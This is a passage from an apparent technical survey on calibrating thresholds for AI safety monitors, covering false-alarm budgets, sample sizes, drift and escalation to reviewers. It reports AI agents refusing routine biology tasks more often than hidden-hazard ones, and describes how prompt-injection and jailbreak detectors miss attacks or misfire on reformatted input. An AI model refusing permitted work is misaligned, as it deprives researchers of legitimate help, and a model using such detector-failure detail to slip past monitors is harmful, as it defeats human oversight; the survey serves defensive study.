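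*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* suggests limiting the false-positive rate in the worst-affected group, or giving each group its own budget. This protects biologists but may conflict with the cost rule. If a larger share of biology requests are harmful, or if a miss in biology is worse, minimising total cost will make the monitor stricter with biologists than with everyone else. An equal budget for every group would keep some harmless users from being much worse off than others, but it would miss more attacks and raise the total cost. The cost formula can't settle this trade-off because it ignores who bears the costs.

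### Strict and permissive settings

The most concrete disagreement about where to set the balance is in biology. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals, contrasts developers who refuse broad categories of biological content with those who allow more but may let through the information most useful for misuse.

Supporters of a strict setting can point to the size of the worst outcomes. If a missed request might contribute to an epidemic, treating a miss as a million times as bad as a false alarm is defensible. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the threshold on the balanced score then falls to 0.01. Each wrongly blocked researcher loses a modest amount, and the total loss may still be smaller than the expected harm from a tiny chance of disaster.

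One reply is that this counts the whole disaster as the cost of a miss, when the rule counts only the part that a block would have prevented. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) list other barriers, including the screening of DNA orders, institutional oversight and the practical difficulty of making a weapon. They also think a single prompt is unlikely to be enough to cause harm. These barriers lower the cost of a miss by an unknown amount, but a strict operator can answer that nobody should rely on the last barrier holding.

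A second reply is that strictness helps only if the monitor can tell hazardous tasks from routine ones. Wintermute and colleagues gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard, often in an attached data file. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones. An agent that does this would catch more hazards by refusing the same number of tasks at random, so its refusals can't be justified however harmful a miss is. The result applies to hazards that a filter can't detect from the wording of a request. Such a filter may do much better on requests that state their purpose openly.

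One argument for a permissive threshold is that when harm is rare, nearly everyone a strict monitor blocks is harmless, and in medicine or biology, blocking their work can lead to deaths. For example, one of the routine tasks asks the agent to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles research on antivenom. A filter that reacts to the word "toxin" could block it.

Most of the people who would be harmed by a miss do not use the service, so they get none of the convenience of a permissive monitor and have no say in its threshold. A company loses customers to false alarms, but the victims of misuse bear much of the harm from a miss, so the company may give misses too little weight. It may also give them too much, because one publicised disaster can ruin a company, while the research questions that users abandon after false alarms attract no attention. Which bias is stronger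 probably varies between companies, so a company's threshold is weak evidence of how much harm a miss does to society.

Wintermute and colleagues read the wide spread of refusal rates as a sign that developers disagree about how much research value to give up for safety. Differences in how well the filters work could produce the same spread, so the refusal rates alone are not enough to tell how far developers disagree about values. They also argue that a consumer assistant open to anyone and a platform for verified scientists should be held to different standards. The cost rule also implies different thresholds for the two. If checking users' identities makes harmful requests ten times rarer, and blocking a scientist does ten times as much harm as blocking a casual user, the threshold on the balanced score rises from 0.91 to 0.999.

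## Does a threshold chosen in testing hold in use?

A threshold chosen in testing often does not hold in use. One that flags 1% of harmless test cases may flag 5% of harmless cases in use, or it may keep false alarms at 1% but miss new attacks. Retraining the monitor can cause this, but a threshold can also fail when the monitor is unchanged. The operator may have tested too few harmless cases, or counted errors per step when users notice them per task. Harmless traffic or attacks may also differ from the test data. With agents, a flag can also come at the wrong moment.

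### Too few harmless cases

With a 1% budget, the simple recipe sets the threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 harmless scores. The false-positive rate is 1% on those 1,000 cases, but on the traffic they came from, the rate will exceed 1% about 46% of the time, because the sample may contain too few high-scoring harmless cases. Tong, Feng and Li found the same problem in a simulation with a 5% budget (*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, 2016). They drew 1,000 data sets, each with about 500 harmless cases, and only about half of the resulting thresholds kept to the budget. Averaging the error rate over five parts of the data did no better.

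An operator who wants to be 95% sure of meeting the budget needs a minimum number of harmless cases. Take the highest threshold the sample offers, so that the monitor flags only cases that score above all *m* harmless cases tested. Let α be the budget, and consider the share α of all harmless traffic that scores highest. If even one tested case came from that top share, the threshold lies within it, and the monitor flags at most α of harmless traffic. The monitor can exceed the budget only if all *m* cases came from the rest. Each case does so with probability 1 − α, so for independent cases the chance is (1 − α)^m. Keeping this chance to 5% requires

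m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

which gives 59 cases for a 5% budget, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. (A handy shortcut is 3/α, because ln 0.05 is very close to −3.)

With a larger sample, the operator can afford a lower threshold. Suppose the monitor flags cases that score above the *r*-th highest of the *m* scores. It exceeds the budget only if fewer than *r* of the tested cases came from the top share, and the binomial formula gives the chance of that:

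P(over budget) = Σ C(m, j) · α^j · (1 − α)^(m − j), for j from 0 to r − 1

The operator picks the largest *r* for which this sum is at most 5%. Statisticians call a value chosen by its rank in a sample an order statistic, and Tong and colleagues worked out this order-statistic rule for any classifier that produces scores. The rule assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed, and ties only make it more cautious. For a 1% budget it gives:

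| Harmless cases tested | Flag cases that score above | Tested cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 298 or fewer | No usable threshold | – |
| 299 | the highest score | 0% |
| 1,000 | the 5th-highest score | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | the 84th-highest score | 0.83% |

So with 1,000 cases, an operator who wants 95% confidence has to aim for roughly half the budget, which lowers recall. A larger sample recovers most of the lost recall. Berlin's rule requires far more than 299 cases because it estimates the rate instead of only setting an upper limit on it. With 299 cases, the operator knows only that the rate is probably not above 1%, so it could be far lower, and recall could be very low too.

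When the sample is smaller than the minimum, lowering the threshold can't help, because if the highest score doesn't guarantee the budget, no lower score will (*Neyman-Pearson classification*, 2018). In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao had this problem with a monitor of web-browsing agents. Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates, and even a 10% budget needs 29. Gao therefore set no threshold and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

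That experiment's test data also looks larger than it is. It contained 2,237 scored actions, but they came from 173 runs, and only 28 task templates had safe runs. Actions from the same template resemble each other, so the formula has to use the number of templates rather than the number of actions.

A weaker guarantee needs fewer cases. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares the 95% guarantee with conformal risk control, which keeps the false-positive rate within budget only on average over many possible samples. For a 1% budget, conformal risk control needs just 99 harmless cases. But if the operator sets the threshold at the highest of the 99 scores, the true false-positive rate exceeds 1% for 37% of samples (0.99^99). Both methods stayed within budget in the experiments, and conformal risk control caught more harmful cases. However, an operator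 who sets one threshold and keeps it for months relies on a single sample, so a guarantee about the average gives little assurance about that threshold.

The same arithmetic applies to a test that finds no errors. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), a benchmark of fraud against AI agents that make payments, one detector raised no false alarms on 80 legitimate texts. Srivastava and Paul report its false-alarm rate as at most 3.8%, not zero.

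### Counting steps instead of tasks

A developer may set the threshold of an agent's monitor to flag 5% of harmless steps, although the rate per task is what affects users. If a harmless task has *n* independent steps, each with a false-positive rate *p*, then

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At 5% per step, this means interrupting 23% of harmless tasks with five steps, 40% with ten (the figure mentioned earlier) and 64% with twenty. To interrupt only 5% of harmless ten-step tasks, the monitor would need a rate of about 0.5% per step.

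Real steps are not independent, because a task that looks suspicious at one step tends to look suspicious at the next. The false-alarm rate per task is only *p* if all the false alarms fall on the same tasks, and *np* if no task gets more than one. For ten steps at 5%, the rate per task could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and testing more steps one by one won't narrow that range.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent holds a secret, such as a token for deploying software, and another agent presses it for the secret over up to 20 rounds. Before each reply, a probe reads the first agent's activations and scores how likely it is to give the secret away. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of steps in ordinary runs. In the test, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks and flagged 5.5% of steps in runs where the agent never gave in. Those runs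 had a median of 23 scored steps, and 59% of them had at least one false alarm. If false alarms had occurred independently at 5% of steps, the share would have been about 69%, so the clustering of false alarms within runs lowered it only a little.

The remedy is to score each harmless task by its highest-scoring step and apply the order-statistic rule to these maxima. Each task then counts as one case, and the steps within it no longer have to be independent. Schirmer and colleagues similarly read Llama Guard's probability of "safe" after every turn of a conversation and choose a single threshold that limits false alarms per conversation.

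When Raghav raised the threshold until about one in twenty harmless runs had a flag, the probe caught only 26% of the runs with a leak. Even this result was optimistic, because Raghav chose the threshold on the test runs to show the trade-off between false flags and recall. A threshold chosen on the probe's own training runs flagged 29% of harmless test runs instead of 5%, probably because the probe had learned to give low scores to the harmless steps it trained on. A threshold therefore has to be chosen using harmless cases that the monitor was not trained on.

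False alarms add up across detectors in the same way. Srivastava and Paul report that seven detectors, each with a 10% budget, together give a review rate of 47%. Seven independent detectors would give 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%. To fix this, they combined the detectors' outputs into one score and applied the 10% budget to that score. In three runs of the benchmark, the combined detector flagged between 6.5% and 7.6% of legitimate sessions. An operator who wants a separate threshold for each category of harm has to tighten the thresholds together until their combined false-alarm rate is within the budget.

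### A change in harmless traffic

All these guarantees assume that the harmless cases the monitor sees in use resemble the ones the operator tested. If they don't, a larger test sample only makes the estimate more precise for the kind of cases tested, and it can still be wrong for the cases seen in use.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with four detectors that read a model's internal signals and one that looks for unusual text. They set 5% thresholds on Dolly, a collection of tidy instructions written for training, and then ran the detectors on ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. They also reset the thresholds on ToxicChat prompts and measured how many attacks each version caught, averaged over twelve families of jailbreaks. Some of the results:

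| Detector and model | False alarms on real users, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama-2 | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| MTK, Llama-3 | 11.6% | 93.3% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe, Mistral | 30.4% | 75.4% | 35.0% |
| Linear probe, Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |
| HiddenDetect, Mistral | 2.6% | 3.7% | 9.4% |

The Dolly thresholds came from only 200 prompts, so some error was likely. But a threshold from an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts gave fewer false alarms for the MTK detector, so the source of the prompts mattered as well as their number. On WildChat, a second set of real prompts, the Dolly thresholds gave more false alarms than allowed in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Thresholds chosen on one set of real prompts worked better on the other than the Dolly thresholds did, though not perfectly.

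The last two columns show that published recall can be overstated. Most of these detectors seemed to catch between 75% and 97% of attacks partly because they flagged far more real users than the 5% budget allows. Held to that budget, MTK on Llama-2 lost 39 percentage points of recall.

A threshold can raise more false alarms than intended even on new tasks from the same benchmark. Gao had monitors predict whether an agent would carry out instructions planted in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections. Each case consisted of ten attempts by the agent. Gao applied the order-statistic rule to 100 cases with safe attempts, then tested the thresholds on different AgentDojo tasks. At the 10% setting, the main activation monitor raised false alarms in 18.7% of the 75 test cases with safe attempts. A text-only monitor and one that combined text with activations each reached 20.0%. If the test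 tasks had resembled the earlier ones, a rate of 18.7% or higher would have had only a 0.17% chance of occurring. Most of Gao's monitors read activations instead of label probabilities, but the statistics of thresholds are the same for both.

At the 5% setting, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction at least once. This failure was different because the monitor also raised no false alarms. Its threshold was above every harmful score. The AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold has to exceed the highest score from up to ten safe attempts per case. In the same experiment, a text-only monitor caught 36% of harmful cases when each case had one attempt and 5% when each had ten, with the threshold chosen separately for each setup. With so few cases, a monitor with a true recall of almost 8% could still miss all 38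 by chance. The study had also required at least 40 cases in advance, so Gao labels the evidence insufficient.

Changes in format can do more damage than changes in topic. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection on altered harmless inputs. One fine-tuned detector flagged 71.9% of them when they were wrapped in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, and 91.8% when they began with text that resembled an authoritative instruction. A software update that changes how an application formats its text could therefore make a threshold unusable. Detectors also failed in opposite ways on unfamiliar subjects. One lost most of its recall on code while its false alarms stayed low, and another kept its recall on code but flagged many harmless legal texts, a difference that the F1 score alone did not show.

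Sometimes the calibration data leave out a kind of harmless case. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi set thresholds to flag at most 10% of ordinary agent runs, then tested them on runs in which a user makes a harmful request and the agent refuses. On most models, monitors that judge the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these runs. Some operators would want to know about such users anyway, but a reviewer with time to check only 10% of these runs could not check all the flagged ones.

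An operator can notice a rise in false alarms without labelling anything, because when attacks are rare, the share of traffic flagged is almost the same as the false-positive rate. A monitor with its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate should flag about 100 of every 10,000 requests, give or take 10. If it flags 150, either the harmless traffic has changed or an unusual number of attacks has arrived, and reading a sample of the flagged requests will show which. The operator can then reset the threshold on recent traffic. A rise in misses is much harder to notice, because missed attacks are counted with the harmless requests that weren't flagged.

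### New attacks

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, froze the thresholds of three small classifiers that detect prompt injection: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Each threshold flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard test set. Biswas then applied the same thresholds to jailbreaks and to documents with an instruction planted in them. Some planted instructions inserted scams or misinformation, and others made the model do a different task, such as translating its answer. A general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, served as a fourth detector, with a score read from its "Yes" and "No" tokens. The share of attacks each one missed:

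| Detector | Standard set | Jailbreaks | Documents, harmful content | Documents, changed task | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 55% | 14% | 65% | 69% | 39.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | 53% | 1% | 22% | 69% | 14.5% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | 84% | 8% | 90% | 97% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 8% | 47% | 81% | 0.1% |

The three classifiers' miss rates range from 1% to 97% at fixed thresholds. New attacks don't explain all of this variation. The classifiers already missed more than half of the attacks in the standard set, so a 1% budget was too strict for them. They missed a much smaller share of jailbreaks.

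The last column helps show what went wrong with the planted instructions. Qwen2.5-7B missed 81% of the task-changing ones, but it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, a tenth of its budget. Its AUROC was 0.909, so it still ranked the documents well, and a lower threshold would catch more attacks within the same budget. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of only 0.42 on the same documents, so a new threshold would not help it.

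Biswas also measured how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack. The average probability they gave to "no attack" was between 0.99 and 1.00 under every condition with enough misses to measure. Most of this follows from the thresholds, which were 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.021 for the smaller Prompt-Guard-2 and 0.004 for the larger. A missed attack has a score below the threshold, so whenever the larger Prompt-Guard-2 misses one, it gives "no attack" a probability of at least 0.996. The finding still matters to anyone who reads a low score as proof of safety. It also matters to anyone who plans to send only uncertain cases to a reviewer, because the reviewer would never see these misses.

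The attacks that the detectors missed were not clearly weaker than the ones they caught. When Biswas gave the documents to another copy of Qwen2.5-7B to summarise, the attacks took effect 38% of the time if ProtectAI-v2 had missed them and 46% if it had caught them. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2, the figures were 44% and 37%. Both differences are within the margin of error.

### Why a low calibration error can hide the misses

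Such misses may not raise the ECE noticeably, because it pools attacks with harmless cases, which are usually far more numerous.

Suppose a test of *N* cases includes *m* attacks that the monitor scored close to zero. Compare its ECE with the value it would have if those *m* cases had been harmless. In a bin of n_b cases that contains a_b of the missed attacks, changing their labels changes the observed share of attacks by a_b/n_b. The gap between the average score and that share therefore changes by at most a_b/n_b. The bin has a weight of n_b/N, so its part of the ECE changes by at most a_b/N. Adding up the bins gives

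ECE ≤ (ECE if the missed attacks were harmless) + m/N

If the monitor scores harmless cases near zero, the first term is small, and the second term shrinks as the test includes more harmless cases. On the attacks alone, the correct answer is always 1, so a missed attack with a score of at most *e* is off by at least 1 − *e*, however many harmless cases the test contains.

For example, a monitor might score 10,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. It gives a score of 0.01 to all the harmless requests and 90 of the attacks, and 0.99 to the other 10 attacks. Attacks make up 0.9% of the requests scored at 0.01, so the ECE is only about 0.1%, even though the monitor misses 90% of attacks.

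In Biswas's test of harmful content planted in documents, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062 on all 838 documents but 0.907 on the 60 attacks alone. Attacks made up 7.2% of the documents, and 7.2% of 0.907 is 0.065, so the mix of cases explains the low overall figure almost by itself.

However, the figure of 0.907 is a calibration error, not a miss rate. This detector caught 78% of those attacks, because even its low scores were mostly above a threshold of 0.004. The smaller Prompt-Guard-2 had nearly the same pooled ECE on the same documents, 0.066, but missed 90% of the attacks. An error measured on attacks alone is also a poor test of calibration, as are Hu's separate figures for harmful items. The useful check is the miss rate on labelled examples of each kind of attack, and someone has to keep collecting recent examples.

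### Flags that come too early or too late

When an agent works through a long task, the threshold also affects when the operator hears of a problem. Raising the threshold can delay the first flag or remove it, but cannot make it come earlier.

Pramod and colleagues therefore count a flag only if it falls within the harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that completes the attacker's goal. Some results for monitors running on Gemma 4 with a 10% budget:

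| What the monitor judges | Split tasks, flagged at all | Split tasks, first flag in window | Injections, flagged at all | Injections, first flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | – | – |
| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Passages that another model call picked out | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

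(The dashes mark a monitor with no threshold that fits the budget.) In the tasks that a user had split into innocent-looking steps, the median window is ten messages long. The monitors flagged nearly all of these runs but seldom within the window, and almost all of the mistimed flags were early.

The percentages within the window are somewhat optimistic, because each monitor was given the threshold that worked best on the same runs used to evaluate it. With thresholds fixed beforehand on other runs, Gemma's results on split tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

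Giving an early flag no credit seems harsh. Of 21 early flags the researchers read, only one came before anything harmful appeared in the conversation. Many of the others pointed to preparatory steps, which a reviewer might well want to see. Giving credit for flags up to four messages before the window raised the results by 14 to 27 points. But if a flag stops the agent automatically, an early one can end a task on little evidence, so an operator may want a low threshold for alerting a reviewer and a higher one for stopping the run.

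A single threshold can give earlier warnings than more elaborate statistics. Schirmer and colleagues compared one with methods that model how scores develop over a conversation. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, one of these methods caught the most, but the single threshold flagged conversations sooner. With Llama Guard's scores, the share of harmful conversations caught stayed below 80%.

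Waiting for stronger evidence may leave very little time to intervene. On Raghav's development runs, the probe had an AUROC of 0.96 for identifying the step at which the agent gives away the secret. The AUROC was 0.75 one step earlier and 0.53, close to chance, for predicting whether the agent would ever give in. A monitor like this is useful only if the system holds each action until the score is ready.

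## When should a monitor pass a case on instead of deciding it?

A monitor should pass a case on when the harm a second review is likely to prevent outweighs the time and effort the review takes. This is called abstention, and it gives the operator a third option besides allowing and blocking. It helps with uncertain cases but won't catch an attack that the monitor scores as almost certainly harmless, so the operator also needs a way to check cases that looked clear.

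### Three actions instead of two

Let *p* again be the probability that a case is harmful. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 100, and a reviewer who is always right costs 0.2 per case. The expected costs are:

allow: 100·p

block: 1 − p

review: 0.2

Review costs less than allowing when *p* is above 0.002, and less than blocking when *p* is below 0.80. The operator should therefore allow cases below 0.002, block those above 0.80 and send the rest to the reviewer. With C_R for the cost of a review, the general rule is to review when

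C_R / C_FN < p < 1 − C_R / C_FP

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits this cost-based approach to Chow (1970), and it is known as Chow's rule. If both kinds of error cost the same, the rule reduces to a single confidence threshold, and the monitor passes a case on when its probability of being right is below 1 − (review cost / error cost). *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies this version to AI agents that can refer a decision to a person.

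When one kind of error is worse than the other, low confidence is a poor guide to which cases need review. A request with a 5% chance of being harmful falls inside the review band, even though the monitor is 95% confident that it is safe. The band applies to probabilities in real traffic, so a balanced score needs a base-rate correction before it is compared with the band. If one case in 10,000 is harmful, the band runs from 0.95 to 0.999975 on the balanced score, and the system should allow a request that scores 0.50.

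The monitor with three candidate thresholds from the discussion of costs shows what review can save. It handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks:

| Policy | Reviews | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block above the high threshold | 0 | 1,000 | 40 | 5,000 |
| Review above the high threshold | 1,060 | 0 | 40 | 4,212 |
| Review above the middle threshold | 10,080 | 0 | 20 | 4,016 |
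| Review above the low threshold | 50,090 | 0 | 10 | 11,018 |

Only 6% of the cases above the high threshold are attacks. That is far below 80%, so at these prices the operator should review those cases rather than block them automatically. Lowering the review threshold from high to middle adds 9,020 reviews a day and reduces the total cost by less than 5%.

### Reviewers who err or run out of time

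If the reviewer misses a share *m* of harmful cases and wrongly blocks a share *f* of harmless ones, then

cost of review = C_R + m·C_FN·p + f·C_FP·(1 − p)

With *m* at 10% and *f* at 5%, the band shrinks to between 0.003 and 0.07. The upper limit drops so far because a reviewer's miss does as much harm as the monitor's. For a case with a 50% chance of being harmful, blocking carries an average loss of 0.5, while passing it to a reviewer who misses one attack in ten carries an average loss of more than 5.

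Limited time also narrows the band. A team that can't read all 10,080 daily cases in the example should read the ones where review saves the most. For a perfect reviewer, these are the cases near *p* = 0.01, where allowing and blocking cost the same. The operator can find the right band by raising the price of a review in the formula until the number of cases fits the team's capacity:

| Reviewer | Price of a review | Review from | Review up to |
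|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.80 |
| Always right | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Always right | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| Misses 10%, wrongly blocks 5% | 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| Misses 10%, wrongly blocks 5% | 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.04 |

These limits depend on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For a monitor, this means choosing both ends of the band by testing values on labelled cases.

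### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases the monitor decides itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Suppose a monitor would make 100 mistakes if it decided all 1,000 cases. If it hands off the 200 cases where its confidence is lowest and makes 40 mistakes on the other 800, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk falls from 10% to 5%.

A risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk changes as the monitor decides fewer cases. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the two ends of this curve, where the system either decides every case or never makes a mistake. It proves that guaranteeing zero mistakes can require passing every case on, even with simple linear classifiers and noise-free data.

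There is also a minimum price for any improvement. In the best case, every case passed on would have been a mistake. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that lowering the error rate from μ to α therefore requires passing on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all cases. Going from 10% to 1% takes at least 9.1%, and real monitors need more because they also pass on cases they would have got right.

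Selective risk can mislead when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a monitor that allows everything has 100% coverage and a selective risk of 0.01%. El-Yaniv and Wiener's definition lets errors have different weights, so an operator can count a miss as 1 and a false alarm as 0.01. Reporting the share of attacks that the system allows without review also helps.

### How well moderators pick out their own mistakes

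Hu tested abstention on the six general-purpose models in the Safety-Flag benchmark by ranking each model's verdicts by confidence. The first three columns of figures are error rates on the cases the model decided. The last column, calculated from them, is the share of all its mistakes that fell in the half it passed on:

| Model | All cases | Most confident 80% | Most confident half | Mistakes in the other half |
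|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.073 | 0.044 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.205 | 0.137 | 0.084 | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.126 | 0.084 | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.255 | 0.209 | 0.120 | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.433 | 0.332 | 64% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.322 | 0.290 | 0.247 | 62% |

Passing on a random half of the cases would catch 50% of the mistakes. Using confidence to choose which half to pass on caught more for every model, but only slightly more for OLMo-2-7B. Even Gemma-2-9B's ranking was far from perfect. With a perfect ranking, it could have reached an error rate of 0.084 by passing on about 10% of cases instead of 50%.

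Good calibration did not predict good abstention. OLMo-2-7B had a low expected calibration error (ECE) but did not abstain well. Temperature scaling can't fix a score that ranks cases poorly. Rabanser's thesis on abstention, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), reaches the same conclusion for machine learning in general.

OLMo-2-7B had trouble partly because the same level of confidence meant different things on different kinds of content. When Hu chose the most confident half within each test set, the model's error rate was 0.193 instead of 0.247. A separate confidence threshold for each kind of content might therefore help such a model.

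Three of the four guard models did better than the average general-purpose model on the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. WildGuard scored 0.069, Aegis 0.083 and Llama Guard 3 0.094, while the general-purpose models averaged 0.140. ShieldGemma did worse, at 0.174. Higher accuracy also lowers this area, so it doesn't isolate how well a guard recognises its mistakes.

Half of Hu's items are harmful, and the error rates count a miss and a false alarm equally. Few operators of a public service could pass even 1% of requests on, let alone half. The results are better evidence of how models compare than of how many errors an operator would catch.

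### Thresholds that come with a guarantee

An operator may want assurance that selective risk will stay below a target. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) developed a method that finds a threshold meeting a user's chosen error rate with high probability. On ImageNet, an image recognition test, the classifier decided almost 60% of the images. The method guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the right answer would be missing from the classifier's five best guesses for at most 2% of the images it decided.

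Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply the idea to models that answer questions. For each candidate threshold, they count the mistakes among the labelled cases that the system would decide and compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. They choose the threshold that lets the system decide the most cases while keeping the bound below the target. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that it cannot meet the target.

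The number of cases needed depends heavily on the type of bound. Suppose the system made no mistakes on the cases it decided, and the operator wants 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 1%. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound requires 299 decided cases, as in the earlier calculation for false alarms, while the simpler Hoeffding bound requires 14,979.

Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes a lucky result more likely. To correct for this with 20 candidates, the operator can divide the permitted 5% chance of failure among them, which raises the number of cases required from 299 to 597. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives an alternative that needs no correction, in which the operator chooses the threshold on one set of cases and tests it on another.

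In Dong and Shinnou's tests, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 21% of a set of common-sense questions. With a 5% target error rate and the exact bound, it answered 57% of the questions and was wrong on 4.3% of those. For Vicuna-13B, the method found no threshold in 86 of 100 trials, and the average error rate in the other 14 was 5.5%, above the target. The guarantee covers all the trials together, including those that find no threshold, so it provides little assurance about the rare ones that do. The published algorithm also skips the correction for testing multiple thresholds. Skipping it can be justified if the thresholds are tested in a fixed order and the search stops at the first failure, but this algorithm continues after a failure.

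Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee, which limits only the average loss. Its standard form requires a loss that cannot rise as the monitor decides fewer cases. The share of all cases that receive a wrong automatic decision has this property, but selective risk, the error rate among the cases the monitor decides, does not. The difference is important at low coverage. If at most 1% of all cases receive a wrong automatic decision and the monitor decides only 20% of cases, up to 5% of its decisions can be wrong.

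| Method | What it promises | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bound on one threshold | Selective risk is within the target with, say, 95% probability | Independent cases from the same source as future traffic; threshold chosen on other data |
| Confidence bound on several thresholds | The same for whichever threshold the operator picks | The same, but with the candidates fixed in advance and a correction for their number |
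| Conformal risk control | Loss is within the target on average over possible samples | Test cases and future cases are interchangeable; loss can't rise as coverage falls |

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that such methods bound different quantities, so they can't simply be ranked by strength. They all depend on future cases resembling the tested ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to make them differ. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) bounds selective risk on changing data by dividing an upper bound on the recent rate of wrong automatic decisions by a lower bound on recent coverage. If at most 1% of all cases received a wrong automatic decision and the system decided at least half of them, selective risk was at most 2%. The bound stays valid however often the operator checks it, but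 it requires labels for recent cases.

When attacks are rare, a monitor can meet a limit on selective risk (the error rate on the cases it decides itself) by allowing everything, so a guarantee on that risk is nearly worthless. A more useful target is the share of attacks that the system allows without review. Showing with 95% confidence that this share is at most 1% takes 299 labelled attacks with none allowed without review, and the result covers only attacks of those kinds.

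### Learning when to escalate

A single confidence number leaves out other signs that a verdict may be wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second, much simpler model to predict whether a language model's moderation verdict was right. The language model could answer "no", "yes", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". The second model received the language model's stated confidence, whether the language model had chosen one of the two inconclusive answers, and several measures of how the probability was spread over the possible answers. If the predicted chance of a correct verdict was too low, the case went to a reviewer.

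The two inconclusive answers can also help determine where to send a case. If the evidence is unclear, for instance because a video frame is ambiguous, a senior reviewer can decide. If the policy doesn't cover the case, the people who write the policy should see it, because another reviewer's decision won't settle the matter for long.

Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error, which they estimated from the business lost when errors drive customers away. On OpenAI's moderation set, they report that gpt-4o-mini's cost was $127 when every verdict was trusted, $132 with the best single signal, and $38 with their method. Their method required 148 reviews, compared with 331 for the best single signal.

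These figures overstate the benefit of review. The cost formula adds the cost of each error the system lets through and also subtracts the cost of each error it catches, so it credits each catch twice. With the costs used in the formula, review lowers the total cost only if more than 64% of the reviewed verdicts are wrong. The reported F1 scores imply that about 105 of the 148 reviewed verdicts, or 71%, were wrong. If each error and each review is counted once, the total cost is only about 7% lower than that of trusting every verdict. When the top answer's probability alone determined which verdicts to review, only about 35% of the 339 reviewed verdicts were wrong, so review would have cost much more than it saved.

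For gpt-4o-mini, the learned method still comes out ahead because it caught nearly as many errors with less than half the reviews. On a harder set of videos in 12 languages, the results were mixed. For two of the nine models, the learned method did worse than trusting every verdict, even by the paper's own cost formula. The method also needs labelled verdicts for training, and the formula assumes that reviewers are always right and that all errors are equally serious.

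### Where to send the case

A human reviewer can look up context, ask a colleague and notice that a policy makes no sense. But people are slow, and an agent may have to stop mid-task to wait for a decision.

A slower second monitor can answer within seconds. The practitioner's blog post *LLM Content Moderation at Scale* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends that a cheap classifier handle most content, a large language model spend one to three seconds on each ambiguous case, and people decide the cases that are still unclear or have the most serious consequences. The formula for fallible reviewers also applies to the second monitor. If it costs 0.001 per case, misses 20% of harmful cases and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones, it is worth using for cases whose probability of harm is between 0.0006 and 0.045.

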